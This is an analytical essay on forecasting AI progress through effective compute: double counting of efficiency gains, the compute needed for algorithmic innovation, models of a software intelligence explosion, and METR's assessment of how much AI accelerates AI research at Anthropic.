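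Longer training runs cannot contribute to growth for long. Suppose a run must finish by a certain date and its developer must choose the chips and methods at the start. A longer run has more time to compute but uses older chips and methods. If the effective compute available per day grows by a factor of G a year, the best length is 1/ln G years. This is just under five months if methods improve threefold a year and the stock of chips grows about fourfold, or 11 months if only the methods improve. Developers who can upgrade chips or methods during a run have reason to run longer, but if run lengths grew by a fifth every year, they would eventually exceed any such optimum.

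### Gains that do not multiply

Multiplying the two rates assumes that each gain is counted in only one of them. Gains from work to restore utilisation on larger clusters can be counted in both, as Byrnes suspects they are in Amodei's estimate. Suppose an estimated threefold annual efficiency gain includes a factor of 1.2 from such work, while the fivefold estimate for compute already assumes constant utilisation. Removing the duplicated factor reduces the efficiency gain to 2.5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12.5 a year instead of 15. Over three years, the double counting makes the forecast 73% too high.

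A similar error arises when a forecaster takes the two rates from different studies. Whitfill and colleagues' method, for example, divides growth in effective compute of about 14-fold by fourfold growth in physical compute, which leaves about 3.5 for algorithms. If physical compute instead grew fivefold, the algorithmic gain falls to 2.8, because the total is still 14. Multiplying the original 3.5 by 5 gives 17.5, which is more than the data support.

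Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that effective compute also works poorly for distilled models, because distillation saves compute only when matching a model that already exists.

Multiplication fails most seriously if compute stops growing. Experiments on older designs suggest that much of the measured gain comes from methods that save more at larger scale, and that part of the gain grows only while developers keep scaling up. Suppose two-thirds of a threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on compute growing fivefold. The remaining third is a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, and the whole gain is

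yearly efficiency gain = 1.44 × (yearly growth in physical compute)^0.455

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Effective compute after three years if gains don't depend on scale | Effective compute after three years if two-thirds do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (current trend) | 3,400 times | 3,400 times |
| 1.49 (only performance per dollar improves) | 89 times | 17 times |
| 1 (compute frozen) | 27 times | 3 times |

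The two assumptions give the same forecast while the trend continues, so they are hard to tell apart using past data from a period of steady growth. After three years of frozen compute, their forecasts differ ninefold. The two-thirds share is only an illustration. Gundlach and colleagues' share of 88% would leave a gain of just 1.14 times a year.

Training compute and capability can also move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's newest flagship would have seen physical compute shrink while capability rose. By definition, the whole improvement then counts as algorithmic efficiency, even though some of it may have come from using more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI expected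 GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, so the longer trend may not have ended, but the trend in the largest runs is a poor guide to how much compute any particular release will use.

### The compute needed to find better methods

Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow if compute became scarce. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the peak FLOP/s of the hardware from the paper that introduced it.

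Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount. These were mostly faster ways to perform the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that they worked, though they often needed many chips to test the speed. Because such methods raise utilisation or save memory, counting them as algorithmic progress can cause double counting in a forecast, though it is harmless in a list of discoveries.

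Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the amount of compute needed is rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. Both rates exceed the roughly 1.3-fold annual growth in performance per dollar that Barnett cites. If the compute and hardware trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

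Barnett's figures could understate or overstate what research requires. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that made a discovery possible, and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and anything companies have kept secret. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Counting innovations also treats a minor improvement as equal to the transformer, so losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.

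Testing at large scale may be the more important constraint. Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look good only at large scale. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, so someone testing the idea in 2019 might have rejected it.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the usual formula, an elasticity above one means that enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute. Below one, fixed compute eventually limits research however many researchers there are. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

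In a 2025 paper that Tadepalli cites, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity for AI research and got two incompatible answers. It was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute as the input. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The difference has a large effect on a forecast. Suppose a company in which compute and researchers start out equally important gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute. The standard formula gives about 330 times as much research if the elasticity is 2.58, and no increase if it is zero. Which figure applies depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, and the examples from Paino and reasoning training suggest that they often don't.

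### AI that improves its own algorithms

Extra researchers could come from AI itself. Suppose AI systems can do AI research and a company has a fixed number of chips. If the systems find a way to run with half the compute, the company can run twice as many of them, and these may find the next improvement sooner. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating this way without more hardware or people.

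Good ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If returns are above one, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research.

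| Returns (r) | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Time until growth becomes infinite in the formula, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Never |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 21 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 years |

Real progress would reach physical limits before becoming infinite, but the table shows that returns only slightly above one would produce a very slow explosion. The published central estimates Tadepalli collected include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

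Anson Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors that work in opposite directions. Several of them assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and his own guess of tenfold would raise the returns substantially. But they also credit researchers with gains that may have come from scaling up compute, which would make the true returns lower. Looking into the question made him think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, though he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes limited compute as the best objection to the idea, although its author has argued that such an explosion might happen.

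### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most models of this feedback treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

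His model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so it concerns the compute used to run models, not to train them. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can replace one another (an elasticity of 0.61), unlimited AI labour would raise total research output at most sixfold if it covered half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90%. The share of tasks that only people can do must therefore keep shrinking quickly. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips still run the same number of AI workers, now spread over more tasks. That fixed workforce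 cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for each condition from recent growth rates. He puts annual growth at 2.5-fold for efficiency and 2.4-fold for staff at leading AI companies. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon to estimate capability. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and works out how research time is spread over tasks of different lengths. With his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to training compute. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate is based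 on little data, since he fitted the distribution to tasks longer than four hours, and only 15 of the tasks with measured human times were that long.

He then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is very noisy.

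The rate of efficiency progress affects the model's outcome more than any other input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

His central rate is a weighted average of four estimates that measure different things. The fall in the cost of running open-weight models, from *The Price of Progress*, gets half the weight. The eight-month halving time for language models, the nine-month halving time for image recognition and the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains get a sixth each. The scale-independent part is only 9% a year. The returns are 1.07 with all four estimates, about 1.26 without that one and about 0.1 with it alone.

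The measure of research effort is just as debatable. If the computing power used for experiments is counted alongside staff, research effort has grown faster and the returns fall to 0.8. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who have grown by only about 23% a year, would put the returns above 4. With the same estimate of algorithmic progress, an explosion can therefore look impossible or very likely, depending on how research effort is measured.

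The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles. This omission makes an explosion look more likely than it should. The model does not cover complete automation of research, and it treats AI with better judgement than the best human researchers only as more efficient. Because of these two limitations, it could miss ways an explosion could happen.

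### Limits to parallel research

Even if AI could do every research task, the difficulty of doing research in parallel would still limit progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same work produce no more than one, because a second copy of an idea is worthless. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

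The distinction between work and depth applies to research as well as to programs. Suppose a project needs ten two-week experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. The project takes at least 20 weeks, even with a million AI researchers. More chips let researchers run more series of experiments at once, but shortening a series takes faster chips, better simulations or some other new technology.

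Standard models omit this limit, so in them enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continuous acceleration.

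AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so their ideas vary less than those of a human team.

Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving AI teams of increasing size a well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and recording the team size at which additional agents stop helping. Until someone does this, historical growth rates can show that returns are too low for an explosion on fixed inputs, but they cannot show that returns are high enough for one.

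### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI systems already help with AI research, but measurements of how much they help vary widely. Anthropic has reported a 52-fold speed-up on a task that involves training code. If work of that kind takes a tenth of a researcher's time, removing almost all of it makes the researcher only 11% faster overall.

The amount of code companies produce is a broader measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI looked for unusually demanding contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The share of working days on which a contributor merged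 such code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own combined benchmark index, the models improved 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

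METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase to the use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, far below the 12-fold productivity gain that employees reported in informal polls. METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing the survey's small sample and how it framed the questions.

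The acceleration has a large effect on estimates of efficiency growth. Suppose benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed for a similar scale, and effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year. If scores now rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 170, each year. If physical compute still grows fivefold a year, annual efficiency growth must have risen from threefold to about 34-fold.

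That figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The same calculation gives a yearly efficiency gain of about 9 at an acceleration of 1.4, and about 4 at 1.1. According to Infobae, METR also notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

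Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all information on the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

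Most of the speed-up so far has come from people working with AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. A forecast that extends the pace since October 2025 already includes the effect of today's AI assistance, so it should add a further speed-up only for assistance beyond that level.
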